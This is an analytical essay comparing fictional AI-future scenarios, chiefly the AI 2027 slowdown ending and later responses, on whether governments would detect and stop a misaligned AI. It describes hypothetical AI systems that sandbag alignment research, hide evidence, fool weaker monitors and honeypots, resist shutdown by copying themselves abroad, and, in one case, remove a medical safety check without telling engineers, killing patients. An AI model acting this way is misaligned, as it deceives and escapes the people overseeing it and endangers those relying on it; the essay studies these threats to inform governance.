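By 2030 in this ending of *AI 2027*, AI systems have helped overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless coup, and countries are joining a world government that has United Nations branding but is obviously under American control. Most people are rich and safe. In an appendix, *AI 2027* leaves open who rules this future. It argues that the committee cannot keep all the hard power while letting democracy run as usual, because people would eventually understand the arrangement and demand the power back. The members would then have to give it up or end democracy.

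The committee members might surrender their control of the AI systems if they disagreed among themselves. Those who favoured democracy could alert Congress, and the AI systems would not fight for one side while the committee was split. The members might instead keep control because some are ambitious, others fear that investigators would uncover old crimes, or their own AI advises them that a takeover would almost certainly succeed. AI 2027 suggests that the real struggle would probably have taken place in 2028, out of public view. Either way, the officials who stopped Agent-4 have replaced the danger of a system that no one controls with that of a system controlled by ten to twenty people.

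### A slowdown that lasts only a few months

The committee's caution also does not last long. In February 2028 Safer-3 gives the president several strategies, including a deal with China that would give everyone more time. Even Safer-3 is unsure whether people could keep control of its successors, and it thinks it could reduce the risk if it could go slowly. The president consults his advisers and the committee and chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose."

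In April OpenBrain builds Safer-4, which is far more intelligent than any human in every field. The tests and the safety case look good, but AI systems wrote most of both. Some alignment researchers beg for more time, because they would have no way to discover a mistake afterwards. DeepCent is close behind, and OpenBrain carries on.

This choice closely resembles the one in October 2027, with worried researchers, inconclusive tests and a Chinese rival close behind, but this time the worried researchers lose the argument. Humanity survives because Safer-4 really is aligned. The officials in the slowdown ending were careful once, when caution allowed OpenBrain to find a training method that worked, but they would not reliably stop a second time. If the researchers had made an undetected error with Safer-2 or Safer-3, this ending would have turned out much like the other one.

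### Why the authors do not recommend either ending

The slowdown ending is meant to show the most likely way for people to keep control after the branch point, even if the whole course of events is unlikely. The race ending, by contrast, was written as the most plausible continuation. Neither ending is a recommendation, as explained in Appendix M.

*AI 2027* says that voting to slow down is better than voting to race, but it rejects many of the other choices in both endings. A second appendix says that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and shows humanity muddling through with luck, "rude awakenings" and virtuous people winning power struggles. Appendix M promised policy recommendations that would look quite different. By July 2026, co-author Thomas Larsen was promoting an internationally agreed slowdown instead, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

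Some readers who share the worries behind *AI 2027* find its slowdown ending hard to believe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about losing control of advanced AI, published a response titled *Thoughts on AI 2027*. It praises the scenario as a whole but calls the race ending the only realistic path in it, and says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". The quick success with Safer-2 is probably one of them.

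### Would Agent-4 have let the vote happen?

Other readers doubted an earlier step, that Agent-4 would wait quietly while the committee voted and OpenBrain locked its memory. Agent-4 knows the methods researchers use to detect misalignment, and it handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it could probably watch the discussion about its own behaviour and ought to have realised that it had been caught.

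Kokotajlo thought this was a good objection and said he had considered it before publication. He replied that Agent-4's abilities might be uneven, making it superb at AI research but not good enough at office politics to get the result it wanted. He also suggested that the committee might have decided out of the system's sight and acted before it could react, and that trying to escape earlier, while people were still collecting evidence, would have been extremely risky for Agent-4. Finally, he said that if a reader believed Agent-4 could have persuaded the committee, that was more or less what happened in the race ending, so the objection was a reason to think the slowdown ending less likely.

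The last reply is a large concession. If it is right, the slowdown ending requires both six votes to slow down and a system that cannot, or does not, change those members' minds. The vote count would then reflect Agent-4's political skill as much as the officials' judgement.

The reply about secrecy is the weakest. The reader who had raised the objection pointed out that OpenBrain would have had to plan, write and test the lock on the memory bank. It is hard to see how the staff could have hidden this from Agent-4, which was in charge of network security. The *New York Times* had also published the memo some time before, so even if the final vote came as a surprise, Agent-4 would have known for weeks that people might vote to stop it. The same reader argued that doing nothing was risky for Agent-4 too, and that it had safer ways to prepare than an open escape.

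Kokotajlo called the objection the best his team had received so far. He said nothing of the kind had happened in the team's wargames, but that the players might have lacked imagination. He went further in early 2026, in his comments on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario AI Futures Project published. There he said a flaw in the slowdown ending was that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He thought a more realistic Agent-4 would have found some way to resist.

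### Four hospital deaths and a new law

The 2026 scenario addresses that flaw. Its author wrote it during a research training programme, with Kokotajlo and Lifland closely involved in deciding what happens. He made two main changes to the original story: Agent-4 resists its shutdown, and OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind it at the start of 2027. DeepCent is more than six months behind.

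Officials get an earlier warning because the race is closer. All three companies need revenue to pay for data centres, so they sell powerful systems sooner than they would like. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update software that dispenses medicine. To make the program faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely used safety check, and some weeks later four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. NeuroMorph's researchers find from its records that it knew about the risk and went ahead without telling the engineers.

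People are already angry about job losses, and protests break out in several states. NeuroMorph withdraws the system from sale. The White House assigns more federal staff to oversee the companies. Congress passes a long-debated bill that requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of their most advanced models for national security testing. The bill also provides $1.5 billion for research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems.

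The story's author argues that selling powerful systems to the public helps wake society up, and in the plot it clearly does. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the government already has staff inside the companies, a legal right to examine their models, and a recent example of an AI system knowingly doing something lethal. In the original story, officials have only the staff inside the companies.

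Four deaths might not have such an effect. A reader who commented on the scenario at AI Futures Project's site thought they would make the news for a day, and guessed that shifting opinion would take something like 10,000 deaths. But the bill in the story has been in Congress for a long time before the deaths, and a small disaster seems more likely to push through a law that legislators have already drafted than to prompt a new one.

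### Two AI systems examine each other

The memo about Agent-4 again reaches the *New York Times*, and OpenBrain, under heavy pressure, locks the shared memory bank without waiting for a committee's order. Elaris and NeuroMorph, which had been discussing a merger, join forces and choose Elaris's Elara-3 as their main system.

Some people dismiss the memo as science fiction, and the White House wants more evidence. The president orders the two leading systems, Elara-3 and Agent-4, to test each other's alignment, so that neither examiner goes unchecked. Both companies must hand over their systems' complete memories and records of past output. The Department of Energy runs isolated copies of each system so that they cannot collude, and allows a week for the tests.

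In that time the two systems devise and run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months. They decode each other's memories, set each other realistic tasks while watching for sabotage, and look for signs of deliberate deception in each other's internal activity. Elara-3 grows more confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is working against its makers. Elara-3 has the advantage of not needing to invent anything, but Agent-4 is more intelligent and less scrupulous. Agent-4 has hidden the most damning evidence, and it draws attention to everything odd in Elara-3's behaviour.

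Human scientists therefore cannot tell which system to believe. The Department of Energy combines its assessment with those of outside experts and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. Their report finds Agent-4 "more likely than not to be misaligned". It also concludes that if either system were working against people, it could probably protect its goals from further training. More safety training, the compromise that appealed to OpenBrain's chief executive in the original story, would not help. The only way to get an aligned system would be to train a new one by different methods, which would mean giving up the most capable AI in the country.

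### The president's order

Federal leaders fear losing to China, but they also think neither country will win if Agent-4 is misaligned. The president orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy. Elaris may keep using Elara-3 under extreme precautions while experts continue testing it.

The White House's standard for acting, that the system is "more likely than not" misaligned, looks bold compared with the hesitation in *AI 2027*, but it is still lenient. Suppose that a shutdown would do harm C, including the danger of falling behind China, and that leaving a misaligned system running would do harm L. If a shutdown removes the danger completely, officials should order one when the probability of misalignment is greater than C ÷ L. A threshold of one half is right only if an AI takeover would be exactly twice as bad as the shutdown. If it would be ten times as bad, they should act at 10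 per cent.

By the same calculation, the committee in the slowdown ending could reasonably act in two steps. Locking a memory bank is a much smaller loss than giving up the system, so a much weaker suspicion justifies it. Waiting for proof before the final shutdown is harder to defend, unless the lock had already made Agent-4 nearly harmless.

In the 2026 scenario, the assumption that a shutdown removes the danger is false. Agent-4 anticipates the order and evades it, and copies survive in China and elsewhere without any American official knowing. Had officials given a shutdown only an even chance of working, they would have needed p × 0.5 × L to exceed C, which would have raised the threshold for p in the second example from 10 to 20 per cent. A halt would still have been right at "more likely than not", but with an even chance of failing.

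The report does not persuade other governments either. Chinese experts rely on a system that is secretly cooperating with Agent-4, and they lean towards thinking Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two. Chinese leaders find it easy to believe that Washington called Agent-4 misaligned because it would not serve American ambitions. DeepCent still freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution, but only after learning a great deal from them.

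By early November the United States is behind China for the first time. The president turns to the Defense Production Act and must decide which company should receive the computing power. Elara-3 looks more trustworthy as testing continues, while Agent-3, OpenBrain's obvious fallback, may also be misaligned. He sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which devotes 20 per cent of its total to alignment and control, compared with OpenBrain's 3 per cent. The White House creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders only at this point.

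### How the order turns out

Agent-4 then offers itself to governments around the world as protection against American domination. Washington threatens to restrict trade with any country that uses Agent-4 and to expel its diplomats. It also offers countries that accept inspections of their data centres a shared 15 per cent of America's AI computing power, and gives close allies such as Britain and Japan limited votes on the Oversight Committee. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4.

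In December Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just regained a narrow lead and is tempted to ignore them, but Elara-3 persuades American leaders to make a deal. An arms-control treaty shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for the first months of 2028, which throws the economy into disarray. In a second agreement, known only at the highest levels of the American government, the AI systems divide up outer space. DeepCent's system gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

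Both agreements hold. Humanity keeps the Earth, a world government forms under American leadership, and people eventually settle other galaxies, though three-quarters of space is permanently closed to them. The author had tried other endings and was surprised that this one was so similar to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He was unsure whether the similarity reflected something real or only his own lack of imagination. It is weak evidence that such events are likely, because he had borrowed the idea of a jointly designed AI to enforce the treaty from the earlier story.

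Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheavals followed by a grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but took it seriously because similar things often happen in his team's tabletop exercises. He could also imagine the United States racing on and winning, or a third world war. The author thought the treaty could equally have collapsed, and wrote the version in which it survives, largely because that was easier to work out.

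### Two governments that stop Agent-4

| | Slowdown ending, 2025 | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A joint committee votes 6–4 to slow down; OpenBrain's leaders must be convinced before the shutdown | The president, advised by federal testers |
| Evidence at the time of the shutdown | Proven lies about hidden research | A finding that misalignment is "more likely than not" |
| Alternative AI | Agent-3, then Safer-1, which OpenBrain has to build | Elara-3, which a competitor already has |
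| Who receives computing power | OpenBrain, from five rivals that consent | Elaris Labs, from OpenBrain |
| Immediate price | The lead over China, regained in about two months | The lead over China, regained in about a month |
| Later price | A small committee controls the most powerful AI | A global crisis, and most of space lost to AI systems |

The president in the 2026 scenario acts on weaker evidence than OpenBrain's leaders demand in the slowdown ending. One reason may be that a company destroys its own advantage by terminating its best system, whereas the president can stop OpenBrain and still have an American competitor to support. That competitor has taken more care, and its system, Elara-3, is already running. Elara-3 is less capable than Agent-4 but can help examine it.

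The committee in the slowdown ending has no comparable system to replace Agent-4. The company's rivals are months behind, and the best alternative is an older system from the same company, which is also misaligned. Stopping Agent-4 completely would leave the committee without a leading AI until someone built another, so it is not surprising that the members want to learn more first. A close race between companies is usually an argument against pausing, because each fears that the others will overtake it, but it can also make it easier for a government to give up any single system, because similar ones are available.

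This helps only if one of the competing systems is trustworthy and officials can find out which. The 2026 scenario assumes the first condition, and its author admits that he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Officials almost fail to meet the second. If Agent-4 had been somewhat more convincing, the federal report might have implicated Elara-3 instead, and the president could have shut down the safer system and given its computing power to OpenBrain.

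## A company that pauses in public, and plans for governments to slow every company

In the OpenBrain stories, the US government is already closely involved with the company when the memo about Agent-4 leaks. In the fictional article about Anthropic's pause, the government has no part in the decision. Anthropic announces the pause and hopes governments will respond with treaties.

The events described below are fictional. The article mixes invented quotations attributed to real people with real news from spring 2026. One reader believed it until reaching a joint statement by five governments, which seemed to come too soon.

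### Two days after the announcement

On a Monday at the end of March 2026, the fictional Anthropic says it will stop developing new Claude models and gives no date for resuming. Its official reason is that internal tests showed its safety techniques were "not yet adequate for models at this capability level". One anonymous source says the newest model only superficially followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that shapes Claude's character, and that the company could not change what lay underneath. Another says weaker AI systems could no longer monitor the model because it could phrase things in ways that raised no alarm. The article's invented reporter cannot verify either account.

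By the close of trading on Tuesday, the chipmaker Nvidia has lost 8.3 per cent of its value, or about $230 billion. Together, public companies with a stake in AI have lost more than $800 billion. Trading in Anthropic's private shares freezes, and analysts expect the price to be 50 to 70 per cent lower if trading resumes, a loss of $150 billion to $250 billion. The company's planned stock market listing is on hold indefinitely.

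The losses matter to the plot because they make the warning hard to dismiss as advertising. In an invented comment, a business professor still suggests a cynical motive, that Anthropic might be hoping for regulations that would protect its position. Even if the losses prove that the company is sincere, it could still have misjudged the danger that led it to give up $200 billion.

Foreign governments react almost at once. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea jointly call for emergency negotiations on a binding international framework, building on the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement in which 28 countries acknowledged the risks of advanced AI. The UN Secretary-General wants to turn a July meeting in Geneva into an emergency session of ministers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, offers to check Anthropic's concerns independently. China's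 foreign ministry expresses "deep concern" and asks for more cooperation through the UN, but no government promises to restrict its own companies.

Much less happens in Washington. Five days before the announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. The bill now gains only three sponsors in the Senate and five in the House, out of 535 voting members of Congress. Legislators want to hear from Anthropic's leaders, but the article reports no response from the president. The White House had recently published an AI framework that emphasised winning the race.

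Anthropic's competitors therefore continue their work. OpenAI's fictional chief executive praises the decision and offers jobs to Anthropic's staff, some of whom are already interviewing there. If nothing else changed, the pause would lead some of Anthropic's researchers to move to labs that had not paused.

### Can the reaction be separated from the reason?

Several readers on LessWrong found the story implausible. One called it wish fulfilment and argued that Anthropic would not stop until it had found something specific that frightened it and would frighten other specialists too. The company has long said that it would need compelling evidence of danger, and it would want to show others that evidence. The reader compared the vague announcement with OpenAI's in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman for not being consistently candid, offered the public no proof, and saw him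 return within days. The reader concluded that powerful people will not do something unusual because of a statement like that.

The story's author accepted much of this but replied that it missed the purpose of the piece, which was to explore how the world would react if Anthropic paused, not to forecast how Anthropic would pause. The author wrote about this because people often say that a pause by one company would be useless, since less careful companies would continue.

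Another reader, Thomas Kwa, thought the two questions could not be separated, since the world's reaction would depend on the evidence. He would think Anthropic was being irrational if it made the same announcement in reality. He also doubted the diplomatic response, because he thought that China mostly does not believe in extinction risk and wants an end to American export controls, and that developing countries are optimistic about AI and would just be confused.

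Kwa has the stronger argument here. The same one-sentence statement could come from a company that had caught its model plotting or from one that had lost its nerve, and a government would have good reason to treat the two cases differently. The author partly agreed, conceding that the reaction was too fast, especially the joint statement, and that the events in the story were implausible together, though any one of them might happen. The author also didn't think the story pointed to a safe outcome, and put the chance of adequate laws below one half even if governments made a serious effort to legislate.

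### Thomas Kwa's version

Kwa sketched a pause, based on much stronger evidence, that he thought governments might act on. Anthropic has three separate reasons to think a model is safe: it is not capable enough to do great harm, it has no inclination to, and monitoring would catch it if it tried. In Kwa's scenario, researchers find that at least two of these reasons no longer hold, and they expect the next model to be worse.

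The company has a two-month lead and has announced nothing yet. It tries the easiest repairs first, such as adjusting the model's internal activity directly, and then has three older models watch each copy of the new one. It trains against the bad goals it has found and redoes part of the training. Nothing clearly works, partly because the model can tell when it is being tested and may be hiding a subtler problem. After three weeks, 40 per cent of the company is working on the crisis. Kwa guesses that the delay costs Anthropic about $2 billion of its value a day, or $42 billion by then.

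With one month of its lead left, the company decides to pause indefinitely and draw as much attention to the announcement as it can. It has learned through private contacts that other companies are seeing worrying signs in their own models. It gives its evidence to the UK AI Security Institute and to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and then presents it to its competitors. Public demonstrations show how close the model is to escaping human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, brings a draft policy to Congress and testifies that the law should force every company to pause. Someone from the British institute appears with him, and ideally Altman does too. A week later Amodei makes the case to the UN, in terms meant to persuade even countries that doubt the risk of extinction.

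This gives officials evidence checked by people outside Anthropic and a request from the company for a particular law. They have neither in the original story. Kwa still claims only that sensible government action would be "at least on the table".

Kwa does not explain how Congress would act in time. Anthropic has about a month's lead left when it decides to go public, and a competitor could spend that month training a stronger model while legislators held hearings. Unlike the bill that Congress passes after the hospital deaths in the 2026 scenario, Kwa's draft policy would reach Congress only with the testimony.

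His version may depend less on Congress than it seems to, because the other companies are already worried and could agree to wait, which would give legislators more time. One reader proposed a more reliable way than private contacts for the companies to learn of one another's fears. Each chief executive could secretly register a willingness to discuss a pause, and the system would put them in touch only if at least two had registered, so no company would have to admit its doubts alone.

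### Which parts of a plan are predictions

The Anthropic story is an attempt to predict what would follow from an unlikely decision. *AI 2040*, or Plan A, does the same for unlikely decisions by a government. Daniel Kokotajlo said on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise "by narrative fiat", but that other countries behave as they naturally would and try to thwart America when that suits them.

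Unlike a prediction, a plan for governments can be good even if they do something else, and Kokotajlo defended Plan A to Axios on those grounds. But a plan is bad advice if following it would not produce the promised result. In *AI 2040*, the American offer to China is advice, while China's acceptance is a prediction about what would happen if Washington followed that advice, so the acceptance needs evidence in a way that the offer does not.

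Plan A's authors do not think it is likely to happen. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the chance of Plan A or something like it as 5 to 20 per cent. The newsletter writer Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives the individual authors' estimates as 3 to 15 per cent. He also reports their estimate that an agreement would have a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Multiplying the lowest and highest estimates for a deal, 3 and 20 per cent, by the remaining 52 per cent gives a chance of about 2 to 10 per cent that governments make such a deal and keep it in good order for a decade. Even with Plan A in place, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe.

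### What governments do under Plan A

The deal is mainly between the United States and China, with no world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies under rules that both governments agree on and can check. The two governments locate nearly all the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that both can inspect. Companies keep building AI, but only up to a limit on its abilities that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising the limit at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe. If they cannot, the pause can continue.

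Companies would have to publish how they train their models and what they do in their research clusters, though conversations with customers would stay private. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should reveal "everything but the model weights". If a lab found signs of misalignment, outsiders could look for the same signs, and the lab would lose less by stopping because its competitors could not exceed the ceiling while it investigated.

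Computing power would keep growing during the deal, so if the deal failed, a new race would go even faster than the old one. To prevent this, both governments agree that each should be able to destroy data centres the other has built since the agreement, either through remote kill switches or because the data centres are in a third country. China might build in Canada, for example, and the United States in Mongolia. The two governments also cap the growth of robots and computing power at a factor of four a year.

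Other countries join in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth, but have little say. Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign states with their own interests, and that the Netherlands, Taiwan and others who make chips or chipmaking equipment would bargain hard. Data centres that a rival can easily destroy might also tempt someone to strike first during a false alarm.

### How Washington and Beijing come to agree

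In the story, AI dominates American politics by the 2028 election, and both presidential candidates try out increasingly dramatic promises about it. A series of shocks, like the arrival of Anthropic's powerful Mythos model, convinces the government that it is losing control. Analysts warn that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone, so the president offers China a joint set of rules. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the first version as a rushed stopgap, which the two countries then build into a more mature system.

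China accepts because it has similar fears and because it is losing. In the story's 2029, the United States has a large lead in AI and far more computing power to extend it, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for Beijing. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project plan was less sure that China would be behind or would believe it was. China leads in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else, and a confident country might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to prevent a defeat it did not expect. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but China would then have less reason to want one, and an agreement requires both countries to be worried enough at the same time.

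Friedman sees a similar difficulty in the terms of Plan A, which attracts China with access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would most dislike. A simple example shows when this would prevent a deal. Suppose Washington values the reduction in danger at 30 points and Beijing values it at 10, but Beijing loses 25 by opening its data centres and research to foreigners. Beijing then needs concessions worth at least 15. If Washington loses as much from each concession as Beijing gains, it can concede anything less than 30 and still benefit, so a deal is possible. If Washington valued the reduction in danger at only 10, no concession would be both large enough for Beijing and small enough for Washington, even with perfect inspections.

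The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* is more hopeful. He does not think the arguments against a deal are obviously stronger than those against limiting nuclear weapons in the late 1940s, although the two sides in that case took a long time to agree on anything. He expects the cap on robots to be the hardest part to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would reject a limit based on how many robots each country already had.

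Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress and would slow too. If he is right, the analysts in his story are wrong to think that slowing alone would give China the advantage.

### What Plan A leaves out

The plan's largest gap is that it describes what a frightened president should do without showing why this president would choose a treaty over the government's other options. A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's announcement thought it strange that the government never takes over the AI companies. Voters dislike the companies, the candidates are competing to sound bold, and a government takeover is a simpler promise than an inspection regime shared with China. The reader also doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence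 would leave private companies in control of it.

Kwa's objection to the Anthropic story applies here too. Something must have frightened America into making the offer, and it would also affect what else the government did. A cyberattack by an American company's AI might lead to a takeover of that company. Evidence of a secret Chinese project might make a deal less likely and a faster race more likely. "Mythos moments" could push politicians in any of these directions, and *AI 2040* depicts the one it recommends. Semafor compared the result to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed.

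Friedman adds that the president could not do all this alone, since an election mandate does not provide the administrative apparatus to carry it out. Private companies own the laboratories, Congress passes the laws, courts hear the companies' objections, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

The second gap appears after the deal begins. In the story's 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators approve it, but American regulators think it is dangerous because the system people used would no longer be the one that was safety-tested. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. In general, countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

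*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules. Each country could cripple much of the other's economy, and the only step before that would be arguing. Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger because radar can detect a missile launch, but no instrument can detect a dangerous training method, and experts would disagree about whether they had seen one. The AI Futures Project author replied that his team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome something better, and thought open research with improvised bargaining was still better than secrecy. That is a fair defence of the plan over the status quo, but it does not explain why two suspicious governments would sign before they knew how disputes would end.

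*AI 2040* also takes seriously an alternative called Plan S, an almost complete pause with no fixed end, and says it might be better than Plan A. Plan S would need less continual bargaining over what to allow, but voters would have to give up much of the wealth that makes Plan A attractive.

### Four strategies from MIRI

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four scenarios for how the world might respond to advanced AI and rate the risks of each. Each scenario is built around a strategy that governments could pursue rather than a story.

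| Strategy | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | Washington races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Leave development to private companies, with limited intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
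| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow one another's projects by threatening to sabotage them | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the judgements of the two researchers, who recommend the Off Switch and Halt and start from the view that superintelligence built soon would escape human control by default. Someone who thought alignment was easier would rate the National Project's risk lower in the first column.

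The Anthropic story takes place under something close to Light-Touch, in which a company may pause but cannot make others do so. Barnett and Scher expect governments to abandon this approach as AI becomes more important to their armies and economies. They do not say which strategy governments would choose instead, but a company's public pause could well prompt the choice.

Under a National Project, the government would itself be racing to develop AI, so researchers would be warning it about its own programme. Barnett and Scher ask how such a project could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous, and leave the answer to future research. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee that votes to continue has the same problem on a smaller scale.

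Threats of sabotage work only while countries can see and reach one another's projects. Security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from getting AI systems but weak enough to let a rival government in, and the two researchers don't know whether it would stay in that range. If a lab paused in this scenario, its own government would also have to convince a rival that the work had stopped.

The Off Switch is the legal, technical and institutional capacity to stop AI development, and the Halt is the decision to use it. Governments can start building the Off Switch before they agree about the danger, since even people who doubt that AI will escape control may want a way to deal with terrorism or an unstable arms race. At first, MIRI's preferred strategy needs only officials who want the option of halting AI development, whereas Plan A in *AI 2040* needs a president who is ready to restrain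 the whole industry.

The Halt needs "sufficient political will", but Barnett and Scher don't explain how governments would come to have it. A more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets out what a coalition led by the United States and China would limit, including the amount of computation used to train a model. This is an agreement for governments that already want to stop. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which studies how countries govern digital technology, doubts that better designs will make governments want to stop. It once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that getting rival states to commit to such a body was harder than working out what it should do.

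One of Barnett and Scher's open questions is what emergency plan governments should have for an AI crisis. A president would need that plan on the day a company announced a pause, well before any treaty was ready to sign.

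## Would officials learn of the danger and believe it?

Every story in which a government stops Agent-4 assumes that the company detects the problem and that officials hear about it and find the evidence convincing enough to act on.

If the company detects nothing, nobody proposes a pause and the story never branches. If the company detects the problem but officials don't hear of it, the executives decide alone. This happens in September in *AI 2027*, when OpenBrain's leaders keep Agent-4 running. If officials hear the warning but doubt it, they will probably side with continuing, as the Oversight Committee does in the race ending. When a government backs a slowdown or orders a halt, the company has usually detected the problem, and officials have heard the warning and believed it. If each of these three steps had a 70 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all three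 would succeed only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

### When nobody notices

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI imagine a company, Galvanic, that builds an AI called Sable, which reasons in a form people cannot read. Sable develops goals its makers did not intend, hides this from the company's monitoring, and gets a copy of itself onto computers that Galvanic does not control. Nobody detects the danger in time, so no researcher writes a memo about it and officials never have a pause to support or oppose.

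In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain catches Agent-4 scheming, but a footnote calls it "very plausible" that a real company would miss it. Agent-4 is already somewhat better than humans at many things, especially AI research. Nobody knows how much effort a leading company would put into looking for scheming, or how many of its staff would know how to look. Agent-4 deliberately sabotages only the small part of alignment research that it expects to succeed or to expose its scheming. Another misaligned system might be able to shape its successor without sabotaging even that much, and would then leave fewer traces.

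Both endings of the story therefore begin with good luck. A reader who wants to know how governments would respond to a misaligned AI also has to consider a third possibility, in which governments never get the chance to respond.

### The evidence against Agent-4

The most suspicious result in the memo is that copies of Agent-4 did better work when random noise was added to them. To sandbag, or secretly do badly on purpose, a system needs a rough idea of what good work looks like and must then avoid producing it. Noise can disrupt the avoidance more than the knowledge, and so improve the work.

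When noise is added, copies of Agent-4 improve on some alignment tasks but not on most other tasks. This difference matters because a harmless effect of the noise would be more likely to appear across all tasks. Agent-4 had expected such a test and did some unrelated tasks badly too, so that its alignment work would not stand out. But it guessed wrong about which tasks the researchers would use for comparison, and a better guess would have removed the pattern.

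The researchers know none of this background. They have found a statistical oddity in a system whose workings they do not understand. People who work with AI are used to oddities, such as some prompts giving better results than others for no reason anyone can find.

The probes, which *AI 2027* compares loosely to EEG scans, pick up thoughts about deception and takeover. But Agent-4 has to think about these subjects when it does alignment research, so only signals that appear during unrelated work are suspicious.

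Even the probe's red flags could be false alarms. Suppose that copies of Agent-4 carry out a million unrelated tasks a day and that the probe wrongly reports thoughts of deception in one task out of every thousand. An entirely honest Agent-4 would set off a thousand alarms a day. To interpret the alarms, OpenBrain's researchers would need to know how often the probe misfires on an honest copy of Agent-4. They have no copy they know is honest, so they can't rule out that every alarm is false.

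The clearest results come from the model-organism experiments, which use deliberately misaligned models. These results suggest that OpenBrain's training and tests would neither cure nor expose a misaligned system, but they don't show whether Agent-4 is misaligned.

These experiments mainly weaken the case for trusting Agent-4. OpenBrain also uses honeypots, staged situations in which a system seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. Agent-4 behaves well in them, but it can tell they are tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work. An official who knows this should find the good results very little reassurance.

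An example with invented figures shows why officials could disagree in good faith about the danger. An official initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Agent-4 is misaligned. After each piece of evidence, the official updates that estimate by comparing how likely the evidence would be if Agent-4 were misaligned with how likely it would be if it were not. The calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent.

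| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if Agent-4 is misaligned | Chance of seeing it if Agent-4 is not | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 20% |
| Alarms from probes | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Better work with added noise | 60% | 20% | 53% |
| Model-organism experiments | Same in both cases | Same in both cases | 53% |
| Contradictory lies about its research | 90% | 3% | 97% |

Before hearing about any lies, this official thinks Agent-4 is about as likely to be misaligned as not. A colleague who starts at 2 per cent and accepts every other figure in the table would be at only 8 per cent. Both could honestly call the evidence inconclusive. If a takeover would be ten times as bad as a needless shutdown, so that a 10 per cent suspicion justifies stopping, the first official should vote to stop and the second should narrowly vote to continue. They might argue about the probes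 when they really disagree about how likely misalignment was before they saw the evidence.

The lies that researchers uncover in the slowdown ending would bring the two officials' estimates much closer together, raising the doubtful colleague's from 8 to 73 per cent. Isolated copies of Agent-4 give incompatible answers to the same questions about work they claim to have done, which is hard to explain if they are describing it honestly. The investigators, who are experts in the subject, also find a discovery that Agent-4 had concealed and a reason for concealing it. This further evidence matters because an AI can contradict itself by mistake, so contradictions alone would not be quite enough. An official would also need much less technical help to understand this evidence, since police and courts expose people's lies in the same way.

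### How the news reaches officials

When the misalignment memo leaks in *AI 2027*, the government has staff on OpenBrain's security team and has wiretapped the company's employees. But these measures were meant to catch spies and protect the company's secrets, and the story does not show anyone using them to pass the alignment team's concerns to the White House. The public learns of the memo only because one employee takes it to a newspaper.

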